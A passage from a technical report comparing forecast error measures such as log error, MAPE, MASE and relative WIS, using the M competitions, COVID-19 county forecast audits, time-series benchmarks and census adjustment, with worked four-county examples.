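A forecast interval that includes zero causes a related problem. An interval from 0 to 2,000 cases is twice as wide as one from 500 to 1,500, but about seven times as wide after adding 1 and taking logarithms. This hurt the baseline's scores. Bosse and colleagues suggest adding a larger constant, such as 10, in such cases, though they note that an interval that includes zero may simply have been an unreasonable forecast.

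They generally advise plotting each country's average score for several constants and choosing the constant that gives large and small places the desired weight. An auditor should make this choice before seeing how the models rank. The choice matters more for US counties than for European countries, because a constant of 1 starts to have a noticeable effect when a county has five cases a week.

### Planning for numbers of patients

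A health service has to plan beds and nurses for a number of patients, and a log error doesn't show how many patients a forecast missed. A forecast that is 20% too low has a log error of −0.22 whether 50,000 patients arrive or 50, but it leaves 10,000 patients unplanned for in the first case and 10 in the second. In *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021) defended the extra weight that the WIS gives to high counts, arguing that it directs attention to the situations that matter most for public health. Bracher is also an author of the 2023 paper on logarithms.

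In that paper, Bosse and colleagues accept that errors in raw counts matter and recommend log scores as an addition to the usual scores. They argue that officials may care especially about when cases begin to rise from a low level, which has little effect on raw scores. Log scores may also better reflect whether a model performs consistently across places and periods. Officials who care about both kinds of error could use a weighted sum of the two scores. They would need to choose the weights carefully, because adding a raw score of 15,840 to a log score of 0.27 gives almost exactly the raw score.

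This reply is convincing for a forecast meant to give early warning. It is weaker for a hospital near its limit, where the same number of unexpected patients does more harm than in a quiet week. Log error also penalizes a forecast of half the actual number as much as a forecast of double, although the low forecast leaves such a hospital short of beds and the high one leaves it with empty beds.

The planning argument is stronger for comparing weeks than for comparing countries. A country's hospital capacity changes little from week to week, so a miss of 10,000 patients is a similar burden in any week. Capacity varies with population between countries, so error per resident is more useful to a planner than error in raw counts.

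### What forecast hubs report now

Hubs in the United States and Europe still use the WIS, but they have no common way of handling differences in population size. CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*, a report on the agency's influenza forecasting project, follows Bosse and colleagues in scoring hospital admissions on a natural log scale, and divides each model's score by a baseline model's score. CDC also left out the national forecasts because national numbers are so much larger than state numbers. Leaving them out matters less on a log scale, where a national forecast has about as much weight as a forecast for a single state.

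Even on a logarithmic scale, the models generally did better relative to the baseline in populous places such as Texas and California than in Alaska and Puerto Rico.

A more recent evaluation led by CDC staff, *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026), scores forecasts on raw admissions. It compares ways of combining the FluSight models over three seasons and reports national and state results separately. In the 2024–25 season, the ordinary ensemble had a WIS of 2,828 admissions nationally and 75 in the average state or territory. In a combined average, the national score would have counted as much as the scores of about 38 average states.

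The national and state results sometimes disagree. In 2024–25, one ensemble that weighted models by their accuracy over the previous six weeks had a WIS 2% lower than the ordinary ensemble's for the national forecast but 4% higher for the states. The state average is measured in raw admissions, so populous states still have most of the influence on it.

In November 2023, the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control replaced its COVID-19 hub with RespiCast, which covers several respiratory diseases. *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2025) uses the weighted interval score and the absolute error to compare forecasts of incidence in 26 countries with a forecast that repeats the last value. Incidence adjusts for population size, but weeks with high incidence can still dominate the average score.

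ECDC advises readers to compare countries by trends rather than absolute numbers, because surveillance systems differ. Log error suits such data because it is scale-free, like percentage error, so a constant share of unrecorded infections does not affect it.

Other researchers avoid averaging over places of different sizes. Becker, Sherratt and colleagues returned to the European COVID-19 data in *The influence of ensemble size and composition* (November 2026). They analysed five countries separately and compared ensembles only on dates that both had forecast, because the WIS tends to be lower when there are few cases. In Germany, Wolffram and colleagues score raw counts of hospitalizations for the whole country and for six age groups. Their forecasting platform has run in real time since autumn 2024.

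*Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England* (Kennedy, Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) divides the weighted interval score (WIS) by population. It also plots the logarithm of this score, which makes large and small scores easier to see on one chart. However, an auditor should not rank forecasters by the average of these logarithms, because taking the logarithm after scoring can reward overconfidence.

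## Forecasts scored against a simple benchmark

When CDC divides a model's score by a baseline's score, it puts large and small places on one scale without dividing by the actual value. If a forecast is off by 50 cases and a forecast of "no change" is off by 100, the ratio is 0.5 in a county of any size. Researchers tried several versions of this idea in the M competitions, which Spyros Makridakis started and which compare forecasting methods on data series of very different sizes. The main measures changed each time:

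| Competition | Results | Series | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 1982 | 1,001 | MAPE |
| M3 | 2000 | 3,003 | sMAPE, median error relative to a benchmark |
| M4 | 2018 | 100,000 | sMAPE and scaled error, each relative to a benchmark |
| M5 | 2020 | 42,840 | scaled squared error, weighted by sales in dollars |

M3 used the symmetric percentage error (sMAPE), which cannot exceed 200%, so one series with values near zero could no longer dominate the average. As its name suggests, sMAPE was also meant to treat high and low forecasts equally, but Egrioglu and Fildes (2020) note that later research found it asymmetric.

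M3 also divided each forecast's error by the benchmark's error for the same series and period, and took the median of these ratios to limit the effect of very large ones. The ratio is undefined or infinite when the benchmark is exactly right. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* cites an M3 series that sometimes has the same value twice in a row, so a forecast of no change then has an error of zero.

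### Why a low forecast can win

Another reason to replace the MAPE was that it rewards low forecasts, as in the earlier example of a county with either 50 or 200 cases. Suppose instead that a county is equally likely to have 50, 100 or 200 cases next week. With this middle outcome added, the forecast with the lowest expected MAPE differs from the median.

| Forecast | Expected absolute error | Expected absolute percentage error | Expected error divided by the forecast |
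|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 66.7 cases | 41.7% | 133.3% |
| 100 (median) | 50.0 cases | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 117 (mean) | 55.6 cases | 63.9% | 47.6% |
| 200 | 83.3 cases | 133.3% | 41.7% |

Raising the forecast from 50 to 51 adds 2 percentage points to the error if 50 cases occur, but removes only 1 point if 100 occur and half a point if 200 occur, so the expected percentage error rises. If the error is measured in cases, the same change adds one case to the error if 50 occur and removes one if 100 or 200 occur, so the expected error falls until the forecast reaches the median, 100. Dividing the error by the forecast instead of the actual value favours the highest forecast, 200.

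Gneiting (2009; journal version 2011), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, proved a general result that covers this example. If a score is multiplied by a weight that depends only on the actual value, the best forecast changes as if the probability of each outcome had been multiplied by that weight. Bosse's rule for percentage error, which divides each probability by the actual value A, is one case. Here it gives the three outcomes probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, so the median is 50.

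Squaring the percentage errors changes the best forecast to the mean of 1/A divided by the mean of 1/A². In the example, this forecast is 67 cases, still well below the ordinary mean of 117.

The size of the incentive depends on how uncertain the outcome is. If the possible outcomes are log-normal, the forecast with the lowest expected absolute percentage error is

best forecast = median × e^(−s²)

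where s is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the outcome. If about two thirds of outcomes are within 5% of the median, the best forecast is only 0.2% below it. If two thirds are within a factor of two, it is almost 40% below. The incentive to aim low is therefore negligible for most estimates of county population but can be large for forecasts of weekly cases.

Gneiting also simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a very volatile asset price. One forecaster, the statistician, knows how the simulation works and forecasts the true mean each day. The other two are an optimist, who always forecasts 5, and a pessimist, who always forecasts 0.05.

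| Forecaster | Mean squared error | MAE | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 25,800,000% |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 139,600,000% |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 1,400,000% |

The pessimist has by far the lowest MAPE without using any information about the price. The percentages are so large because the simulated price is often close to zero. A forecaster who always gave a number just above zero would have a MAPE of 100%.

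The pessimist also narrowly wins on mean absolute error, because this error is lowest for a forecast of the median and the statistician reports the mean. In this simulation, the median is less than half the mean.

Gneiting recommends matching the forecast to the measure. The organiser of a contest can announce the measure in advance, so that entrants can aim for the best score, or ask for a particular quantity, such as the mean or the median, and use a measure that rewards reporting it. Gneiting argues that if a contest uses measures that favour different forecasts, entrants should be allowed to submit a separate forecast for each measure.

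This makes a contest fair, but the winning forecast may still not be useful. In the example, a hospital that asked for the forecast with the lowest expected percentage error would be given 50 cases, although there is a two-in-three chance of at least 100. The remedy also can't be applied to forecasts that have already been made. Teams in the Forecast Hub submitted quantiles, and scoring their medians by MAPE would favor teams whose medians were too low.

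Gneiting recommends that businesses reconsider the measure, which 44% to 52% of respondents used in three surveys published between 1995 and 2007. *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data* (2018) repeats the warning for influenza forecasting, where the MAPE is common. In its comparison of one-step-ahead forecasts, a naive method beat the statistical models on both absolute error and absolute percentage error.

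### Dividing by past changes

In 2006, Hyndman and Koehler proposed dividing forecast errors by the errors that a simple forecast would have made in the past. If the benchmark is "no change", the divisor Q is the average absolute change from one period to the next in the data available before the forecast:

scaled error = (F − A) / Q

The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) is the average of these errors with their signs removed. For seasonal data, Q can be the average change from the same season a year earlier.

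Suppose a small county reported 3, 0, 2, 5, 4 and 3 cases in the last six weeks. The changes are 3, 2, 3, 1 and 1, so Q is 10/5 = 2. A large county reported 1,300, 1,000, 1,200, 1,500, 1,400 and 1,300 cases, which gives a Q of 200. Here are forecasts for the next two weeks:

| County and week | Forecast | Actual value | Absolute percentage error | Absolute scaled error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, week 1 | 2 | 0 | undefined | 1.0 |
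| Small, week 2 | 3 | 4 | 25% | 0.5 |
| Large, week 1 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 20% | 1.0 |
| Large, week 2 | 1,300 | 1,400 | 7.1% | 0.5 |

The MASE is 0.75 in both counties, so the average error was three quarters of the average weekly change in the past. The large county's numbers are the small county's multiplied by 100, plus 1,000. Neither the multiplication nor the addition changes the MASE, so it also works for temperatures, unlike percentage error.

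The mean absolute scaled error can still be calculated for a week with no cases because the actual value is not in the divisor. The divisor is also fixed before the outcome is known, so forecasters have no incentive to aim below the median. Franses (2015), in *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error*, adds that the measure, unlike various others, suits the standard statistical tests of whether two forecasts are equally accurate.

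The divisor can still be too small. If a county had 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1 cases in the last six weeks, Q is 0.2. A forecast of 1 when 10 cases occur then has an absolute scaled error of 45, which can dominate the average over many counties. If a county's history is flat, Q is zero and the scaled error is undefined. An auditor would therefore have to drop the 23 Utah counties that reported no cases for more than a year.

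A volatile history, by contrast, makes the scaled error smaller. Suppose two counties each have 1,000 cases and both forecasts are 100 too low. If cases usually change by 200 from one week to the next in the first county and by 50 in the second, the scaled errors are 0.5 and 2. The first forecast is more impressive, but both counties have the same number of unexpected patients.

Some of the volatility may come from poor reporting. If a county has 50 cases every week but reports them every two weeks, its data will alternate between 0 and 100. Q is then 100, and a constant forecast of 50 has a scaled error of 0.5. A county with poor reporting could therefore appear to have good forecasts.

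A forecast can have a MASE above 1 and still beat the benchmark. The denominator of MASE is usually the average change over one period in the historical data, but a forecast may look four weeks ahead, where a forecast of no change would also have larger errors. The weeks being forecast may also be more volatile than the history. Dividing by the benchmark's average error over the same weeks avoids both problems, though it requires enough weeks to keep that average from being close to zero.

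### From M4 to M5

M4 combined the new measure with the sMAPE. The University of Nicosia's *M4 competition* page gives the overall weighted average (OWA) as the official measure for single-number forecasts:

OWA = ½ × (sMAPE / benchmark's sMAPE + MASE / benchmark's MASE)

The benchmark repeated the latest value after adjusting for the season. An OWA of 0.9 means the two errors were on average 10% lower than the benchmark's. Combining the measures made the score depend less on either one, but they can favour different forecasts. Suppose next month's sales have a 40% chance of being 1 and a 20% chance each of being 8, 9 or 10. The expected MASE is lowest for a forecast of 8, the median, but the expected sMAPE is slightly lower for 9, so a forecaster who had to submit one number could not minimise both.

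M4 excluded products and other series with many zeros. M5 could not, because it focused on retail sales (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2021, *The M5 Accuracy competition*) and used daily sales of individual products at Walmart. Many of these products had no sales on most days, so a measure based on absolute errors would reward a forecast of zero.

M5 therefore used squared errors, which favour the mean:

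scaled squared error = √(average squared forecast error / average squared daily change in the past)

The final score weighted each series by its recent sales in dollars, so expensive and popular products counted for more. It also covered totals for stores, states and product categories. Size therefore affected the average again, but this was a deliberate choice to reflect what mattered to the retailer. A county audit could similarly weight errors by population or public spending.

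### Small counties and the Forecast Hub's baseline

Lopez and colleagues used a benchmark to evaluate COVID-19 case forecasts for different places from July 2020 to December 2021. Their measure, the relative weighted interval score (WIS), compares a model's WIS with that of the Forecast Hub's baseline. The baseline repeats the latest count as its forecast and bases its intervals on its past errors. A relative WIS below 1 means that the model did better than the baseline.

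Different teams forecast different places and weeks, so a simple ratio of average scores could favour a team that skipped the ones that were hard to forecast. The relative WIS instead takes the ratio of average scores for every pair of models, using only the forecasts both made. The geometric mean of each model's ratios is then divided by the baseline's geometric mean.

Suppose model A's score is 0.8 times model B's and 0.6 times the baseline's, and B's is 0.9 times the baseline's. The geometric means, which include each model's ratio of 1 with itself, are (1 × 0.8 × 0.6)^(1/3) = 0.78 for A and (1 × 1/0.6 × 1/0.9)^(1/3) = 1.23 for the baseline. A's relative WIS is 0.78 / 1.23 = 0.64, slightly worse than its direct ratio of 0.6 to the baseline, because the comparison with B also counts.

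Seven models beat the baseline for states and territories, and 11 beat it for the nation. Among models that covered the nation, states and counties, most had a lower relative WIS in larger places. The pattern also held among counties, which Lopez and colleagues divided into five groups by population. One model from Los Alamos National Laboratory beat the baseline for states but scored worse than it in smaller counties.

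Three models showed the reverse pattern, and one showed no clear pattern. The Hub's ensemble had nearly the same relative WIS at every scale, always below 1. Lopez and colleagues note that forecasting systems for other diseases have done better in smaller areas.

They had expected small counties to have better scores before adjustment, simply because those counties report few or no cases. Comparing the scores with the baseline removes this advantage. They suggest that the remaining pattern reflects chance, which matters more when there are few cases.

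A simple calculation supports this. Suppose cases occur independently and their expected number rises by 20% from one week to the next. A perfect forecaster knows next week's expected number, while the benchmark repeats this week's actual count. If this week's expected number is μ, their typical errors are

perfect forecaster: √(1.2μ)

benchmark: √((0.2μ)² + 2.2μ)

The benchmark's error includes the growth it misses and the random variation in both weeks.

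| Expected cases this week | Perfect forecaster's typical error | Benchmark's typical error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 0.71 |
| 500 | 24 | 105 | 0.23 |
| 50,000 | 245 | 10,005 | 0.02 |

Even a perfect forecaster could reduce the typical error by no more than 29% in the smallest county, compared with 98% in the largest. A relative score close to 1 in a small county may therefore be near the best possible. It does not prove that the teams neglected small counties or that their models were poorly suited to them.

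The relative WIS shows that the forecasts added less to what a health officer in a small county already knew. With some models, the officer would have done better with the latest count and the baseline's wide intervals. But it does not show how far off the forecasts were, in cases per resident, or whether they were too high or too low.

The intervals matter here because most models were overconfident. According to Lopez and colleagues, the baseline beat most models in periods of rising or falling cases only because its intervals were wider. A model could therefore have a better median forecast than the baseline but a worse WIS.

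Size had a similar effect on the Census Bureau's town and village estimates for 2000. In places with 10,000 to 24,999 people, their MAPE was about half that of the unchanged 1990 counts, but in the smallest places it was higher than that of the 1990 counts.

### Benchmarks for general-purpose forecasting models

Since 2024, researchers have used scaled errors to compare general-purpose forecasting models, which learn from many data series and can then forecast a new one without further training. In this field, "benchmark" usually means the collection of test data, and "baseline" means the simple forecast. The usual baseline is Seasonal Naive, which repeats the value from the same point in the previous season, such as the same hour yesterday.

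*GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) introduced a collection of 144,000 series from 23 datasets. It originally used the MAPE to score single-number forecasts and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is related to the WIS, to score forecasts of whole distributions. It divided each score by Seasonal Naive's.

In four of the seven subject areas, the best model by MAPE was different from the best model by CRPS. For data on nature, the neural network N-BEATS had about twice the baseline's MAPE but a 41% lower CRPS. Values near zero could produce such a gap by inflating the MAPE, though the measures differ in more than their divisors, since the CRPS also takes account of the forecast's uncertainty.

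The change history in Melady's *GIFT-Eval*, a copy of the leaderboard's code, records a switch to MASE and the geometric mean. Since August 2025, users have been able to rank models by either MASE or CRPS, according to Salesforce AI Research's *GIFT-EVAL* documentation. *t0* (2026) presents a new forecasting model and calls GIFT-Eval the standard benchmark for such models. One version of t0 has an overall MASE of 0.69, 31% below the baseline's.

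GIFT-Eval divides twice, as *This Time is Different* (2025) explains. It first divides each series' error by the baseline's past error, and then divides the result by the baseline's MASE on the test data. For a single series the first divisor cancels out:

(model's error / Q) / (baseline's error / Q) = model's error / baseline's error

In a dataset with many series, the first division determines how much weight each series has. GIFT-Eval approximates the CRPS with a quantile loss that adds up errors across series before dividing, so series with large values dominate the dataset's score, as large counties do in the pooled percentage error.

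GIFT-Eval uses a geometric mean to combine results across 97 settings, each pairing a dataset with a forecast length. The choice of mean matters because an arithmetic mean of error ratios can make two equally good forecasts each look worse than the other. If a model has half the baseline's error on one task and double on another, the arithmetic mean is 1.25, and it is still 1.25 when the model and baseline are swapped. The geometric mean is √(0.5 × 2) = 1 in both cases. Egrioglu and Fildes cite an earlier recommendation to use a geometric mean of error ratios as an alternative to the MASE.

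Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *fev-bench*, use 100 tasks and score single-number forecasts by MASE. For whole distributions, they divide each series' quantile loss by the same past error, so large series do not dominate. They checked that none of their tasks has the near-zero divisors that a flat history can produce. They then calculate a skill score:

skill score = 1 − geometric mean of (model's error / Seasonal Naive's error)

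Errors of 0.5 and 0.8 times the baseline's give a skill score of 1 − √(0.5 × 0.8), or about 37%. To limit the effect of extreme results, Shchur and colleagues raise error ratios below 0.01 to 0.01 and lower those above 100 to 100.

They also report a win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins, regardless of margin. On MASE, FlowState had a higher win rate than TabPFN-TS (70.5% versus 63.9%) but a lower skill score (27.8% versus 29.8%).

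Newer papers still use these methods. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) uses the skill score to compare its model with a field of 29 methods on fev-bench, where TimesFM-3 ranks first and TabPFN-3.5 sixth. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) uses the skill score and win rate, but its baseline repeats the last value.

When tasks have equal weight, a task with three series can count as much as one with thousands, so individual series have unequal weight. *Zero-shot Forecasting by Simulation Alone* (2026) uses the geometric mean for GIFT-Eval but weights datasets by their number of series when it combines M1, M3, M4 and a tourism competition. M4 has 100,000 series, so it gets nearly all the weight in that combination.

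The skill score ranks models in the same order whichever baseline it uses, as long as no ratio reaches the limits of 0.01 and 100, because a new baseline multiplies every model's geometric mean by the same number. In an audit that compares places, however, the choice of baseline can change the ranking. Suppose a model's error is 10 cases in each of two counties. If the baseline's errors are 20 and 40, the ratios are 0.5 and 0.25, and the second county seems to have the better forecast. If another baseline's errors are 40 and 20, the ratios are reversed and the first county seems to have the better forecast.

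## One set of county forecasts judged by several measures

Changing the measure, like changing the baseline, can reverse a comparison between places. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether rural or urban counties got worse forecasts of weekly COVID-19 cases, and has one week of data from four invented counties:

| County | Residents | Cases last week | Forecast for this week | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
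| R1 (rural) | 10,000 | 25 | 30 | 20 |
| R2 (rural) | 20,000 | 150 | 160 | 200 |
| U1 (urban) | 1,000,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 5,000 |
| U2 (urban) | 500,000 | 2,000 | 2,400 | 4,000 |

Each group has one forecast that was too high and one that was too low. The last column below shows the absolute error divided by the error of a "no change" forecast, which repeats last week's count.

| County | Absolute error | Percentage error | Absolute error per 100,000 residents | Log error | Error relative to no change |
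|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 10 | +50% | 100 | +0.405 | 2.0 |
| R2 | 40 | −20% | 200 | −0.223 | 0.8 |
| U1 | 1,000 | +20% | 100 | +0.182 | 0.5 |
| U2 | 1,600 | −40% | 320 | −0.511 | 0.8 |

Here are the results for the two groups:

| Measure | Rural | Urban | Worse forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error (cases) | 25 | 1,300 | urban |
| MAPE | 35% | 30% | rural |
| Pooled percentage error | 22.7% | 28.9% | urban |
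| Mean error per 100,000 residents | 150 | 210 | urban |
| Mean absolute log error | 0.314 | 0.347 | urban |
| Mean error relative to no change | 1.4 | 0.65 | rural |

### Which county causes each reversal

The urban group has a higher MAE because urban counties have more cases. If both urban forecasts had been off by only 1%, the urban MAE would be 45 cases, still above the rural MAE of 25.

R2 and U1 were both off by 20%, so the comparison of MAPEs depends only on R1's 50% and U2's 40%. R1's 50% is an error of ten cases. Two late test results could raise R1's reported count from 20 to 22, which would lower the rural MAPE to 28% and make the urban forecasts worse by this measure.

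Log error reverses the order of R1 and U2 because R1's forecast was too high and U2's was too low, not because of county size. R1's forecast was 1.5 times the actual value, while U2's actual value was 1.67 times the forecast, so U2's forecast was wrong by the larger factor.

The pooled percentage error gives R1 very little weight because R2 had 200 of the 220 rural cases. The rural figure is therefore close to R2's 20%.

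Error per resident depends on incidence as well as percentage error. R1 had 200 cases per 100,000 residents and U1 had 500, so a 50% error in R1 and a 20% error in U1 both come to 100 cases per 100,000. U2 had 800 cases per 100,000, which makes its error per resident the largest of the four.

The comparison with a no-change forecast depends on the previous week's count. R1's cases fell by 5, so repeating the last count would have had half the forecast's error. Cases rose by 2,000 in each urban county. The forecast for U1 overshot the rise and the one for U2 predicted only a fifth of it, but both were closer to the actual count than the previous week's count was. If R1 had reported 40 cases the week before, with all forecasts and outcomes unchanged, its ratio would be 0.5 and the two groups would tie at 0.65.

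### Dropping the county with 20 cases

If the auditor excludes counties with fewer than 100 cases, as Gursoy and Kakadiaris did, this removes R1 and leaves R2 as the only rural county.

| Measure | Rural, both counties | Rural, without R1 | Urban |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPE | 35% | 20% | 30% |
| Mean signed percentage error | +15% | −20% | −10% |
| Mean error per 100,000 residents | 150 | 200 | 210 |
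| Mean absolute log error | 0.314 | 0.223 | 0.347 |
| Mean error relative to no change | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.65 |

Once R1 is removed, the urban group has the higher MAPE. The measure of bias changes even more. With R1, the forecasts seem too high in rural counties and too low in urban ones. Without it, they seem too low in both groups, and by more in the rural one.

Removing R1 lowers the rural group's percentage error but raises its error per resident, because R1 had the highest percentage error of the four counties and tied with U1 for the lowest error per resident.

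The rule also depends on the outcome, which creates the forecaster's dilemma described earlier. If R1 had reported 120 cases, the auditor would have kept it, and its forecast of 30 would have had an error of −75%. The rule therefore includes that forecast when it is far too low but excludes it when it is too high.

### What the real audits divided by and left out

The real cases differ in the same ways as these calculations:

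| Case | Divisor | What has equal weight | What was left out | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 county estimates (Yowell and Devine) | census count | each county | nothing | records beat housing counts |
| Ten-year county forecasts (Swanson and colleagues) | census count | each county, with large errors compressed | 21% of counties | the MAPE overstates typical error |
| Census tract projections (Baker and colleagues) | census count | each tract | the 11% of tracts with an empty age group | a few extreme errors inflate the MAPE |
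| COVID-LSTM's MAPE (Lucas and colleagues) | reported cases | each large county | all but the 50 most populous counties | COVID-LSTM was best at two to four weeks |
| First fairness audit (Gursoy and Kakadiaris) | reported cases | each county-week | county-weeks with under 100 cases, about 73% of the data | forecasts ran lower in White counties |
| Second fairness audit (Abrar and colleagues) | residents | each observation | the highest 1% of losses | errors were larger where more residents were Hispanic |
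| European forecasts (Bosse and colleagues) | none, but logarithms taken | each country and week, roughly | 13% of actual values and a few wild forecasts | the ensemble was best on both scales |
| Zellner's ranking in the M-competition | none | each squared unit of error | nothing | one method was best, but five series dominated |

Lucas and colleagues chose their 50 counties by population, which they knew before the test began. The exclusions in the tract study, the two fairness audits and the European study depended at least partly on the outcomes or the errors, so they could change the results the way dropping R1 does.

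The results for the records method and the European ensemble hold under more than one measure, but the two fairness audits each used only one divisor.

### Accuracy in a typical county

To estimate how far off a county's forecast is likely to be, an official needs the median absolute percentage error for counties of similar size.

Any average that weights counties equally depends on where the borders are. Cohen and Zhang (1988), in *Some Comments on Schirm and Preston*, adopt a test from the statistician John Tukey. The total loss (the summed harm from all the errors) should stay the same if every area is split into the same number of identical parts.

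Splitting a county can change the MAPE even if no forecast changes. Suppose U2 became four identical counties, each with an error of −40%. The urban MAPE would rise from 30% to 36%, above the rural 35%, while the pooled percentage error would remain 28.9%. Weighting counties equally makes sense if each has its own health officer who relies on its forecast, but it makes less sense if the borders are arbitrary.

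### Sharing out a fixed budget

Suppose a state divides $1 million among the four counties in proportion to forecast cases. This table compares the payments with what the counties would have received if the state had known the actual cases:

| County | Payment by forecast | Payment by actual cases | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | $3,500 | $2,200 | +$1,300 |
| R2 | $18,600 | $21,700 | −$3,100 |
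| U1 | $698,500 | $542,300 | +$156,200 |
| U2 | $279,400 | $433,800 | −$154,400 |

About $157,500, or 15.8% of the budget, goes to the wrong county. This percentage, the index of dissimilarity, is half the error of shares from the 2010 county comparison. *Evaluation of 2000 Subcounty Population Estimates* uses this index in place of the MAPE to judge how well the Census Bureau distributed each county's population among its towns.

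Almost all of the misdirected money moves between the two urban counties, but the rural counties are worse off as a group. Together they receive about 7% too little, while the urban counties together receive 0.2% too much.

Errors that affect all counties in the same proportion would not change the payments, so a measure for this purpose should ignore them.

### Count losses and share losses in the census

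The U.S. government faced this choice after the 1990 census, when it had to decide whether to adjust the counts for people the census had missed. In *Wisconsin v. City of New York* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court explained the adjustment method with the example of a pumpkin patch. A quick count finds 10,000 pumpkins, including 1,000 in one tenth of the patch. A careful recount of that tenth finds 1,100, so the estimate for the whole patch is 11,000.

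Adding 10% to every area's count leaves each area's share the same. An adjustment changes the shares only if the estimated proportion of people the census missed differs between areas. If those estimated differences are wrong, the adjustment can improve the national total but make the shares less accurate. In the opinion's example, a census misses 10 million people, and adding all of them to a single state would correct the total but badly distort the shares.

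The Secretary of Commerce decided against adjusting the census in July 1991. The Secretary gave getting the shares right ("distributive accuracy") priority over numerical accuracy, and was not confident that adjustment would improve the shares. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the decision. It found no constitutional ground for preferring numerical accuracy, and said that a preference for distributive accuracy seemed to follow from the census's purpose of dividing seats in the House of Representatives among the states.

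Cohen and Zhang (1988), in *A Comparison of Aggregate and Proportional Loss Functions in Adjustment*, had already shown how much accuracy in counts can differ from accuracy in shares. They imagine a census that counts every woman and no men. Its counts would be far too low, but its shares would be good enough to divide seats or money.

They also show how the two kinds of loss are related. A common loss for counts squares each error and divides it by the actual value. If F and A without subscripts are the totals, it splits into two parts:

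(F₁ − A₁)²/A₁ + … + (Fₙ − Aₙ)²/Aₙ = share loss + (F − A)²/A

share loss = F² × [(F₁/F − A₁/A)²/A₁ + … + (Fₙ/F − Aₙ/A)²/Aₙ]

For the four counties, the count loss is 853. The error in the total accounts for 43 of this and the errors in the shares for 810. A better forecast of the total number of cases would therefore have reduced the loss very little.

Cohen and Zhang then tested simple adjustments on two artificial populations. Each adjustment multiplied the count of minority residents by one factor and the count of everyone else by another. Of the randomly chosen adjustments that beat the census on state counts, only 41% also beat it on state shares in one population, and 52% in the other. But when the factors were reasonably close to the best values, the losses for counts and shares led to the same decision about adjusting at least 89% of the time.

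How often two losses agree also depends on which two are compared. In a simulation designed by Schirm and Preston, the absolute and squared errors of state shares agreed on whether to adjust in 77% of runs. Cohen and Zhang repeated the simulation with the count loss and share loss above, which agreed in 92% of runs. They also found that disagreements became rarer as the adjustment improved.

### A result from the 2000 census that depended on the loss

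Mulry and ZuWallack (2002), in *Confidence Intervals and Loss Functions*, compared the 2000 census with figures adjusted using the Census Bureau's revised coverage survey. The true populations were unknown, so Mulry and ZuWallack estimated the bias and variance of each set of figures. They defined loss as the expected squared error (squared bias plus variance) divided by the census count, or by the census share when evaluating shares.

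This table gives the census's loss divided by the adjusted figures' loss. A ratio above 1 means that the adjusted figures were more accurate.

| Population of place | Places | Ratio for counts | Ratio for shares of the U.S. population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 to 50,000 | 595 | 2.88 | 3.67 |
| 50,000 to 100,000 | 322 | 2.37 | 3.85 |
| 100,000 or more | 223 | 0.76 | 3.78 |

For the 223 largest places, the census was better on counts and the adjusted figures were much better on shares. The adjusted figures were therefore the better choice for dividing a national budget, and the census was the better choice for finding the number of residents in each large city.

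The totals help explain the split. Mulry and ZuWallack's best estimate of the combined population of these places was 71.51 million. The census count was 71.83 million and the adjusted figure was 71.97 million, so both were too high, the adjusted figure more so. This excess adds to the loss on counts, but it cancels out of the shares to the extent that figures for the rest of the country were also too high.

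Nine cities with more than a million people account for 90% of the gap between the two losses on counts. Mulry and ZuWallack write that most of the adjusted figures' error appears to lie in these nine, but by their own numbers the share is 37%. In the other 214 places, the two losses were nearly equal, with a ratio of 0.96.

The result also depends on the estimates of bias, so choosing the right loss does not help much if the errors that go into it are unknown. When Mulry and ZuWallack assumed that the adjusted figures had almost no bias, the ratio for counts in the 223 places rose from 0.76 to 2.06, which favours adjustment. *Adjusting the U.S. Census of 1990* argues that the Bureau's earlier analysis also relied on unreasonable assumptions, and that more realistic ones favoured the census.

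### Planning hospital beds

A hospital planner needs to know how many more patients will arrive than planned for. Suppose 5% of cases need a bed, and each county keeps 12 beds per 100,000 residents beyond those its forecast calls for.

R2 had 40 more cases than forecast, so it needs 2 extra beds and has 2.4 available. U2 had 1,600 more, so it needs 80 extra beds but has only 60, and 20 patients go without. The forecasts for R1 and U1 were too high, so no patient in either county goes without a bed, even though R1 has the largest percentage error of the four.

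Shortfall per resident is the useful measure here because spare capacity is roughly proportional to population. The measure must show whether the forecast was too low or too high, since being one bed short usually does more harm than having one bed empty. If it does nine times as much harm, the planner should prepare for the 90% quantile of the forecast, and the auditor should score that quantile by its pinball loss.

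### Testing equal treatment

An auditor checking forecasts for fairness can ask whether the forecasters did equally good work for each group or whether their errors harmed each group equally. Percentage error and log error suit the first question, provided the auditor compares counties of similar size. Error per resident suits the second.

The comparison with no change instead measures how much the forecasts added to what was already known about each group. In R1, the forecasts were less accurate than assuming no change.

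All these comparisons need enough counties to distinguish a real difference from chance. The mean signed percentage errors of the rural and urban groups, +15% and −10%, are 25 points apart, but four of the six ways to assign two rural and two urban labels to the four counties give a gap at least that large. The p-value is therefore 67%, so the gap is no evidence that forecasters treated the groups differently.

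Gursoy and Kakadiaris recommend repeating the test for each type of group and for combinations of groups. For example, someone auditing county forecasts could check rural counties with large Hispanic populations separately, since a problem there might not show up in an average over all rural counties.

### Asking the people who use the forecasts

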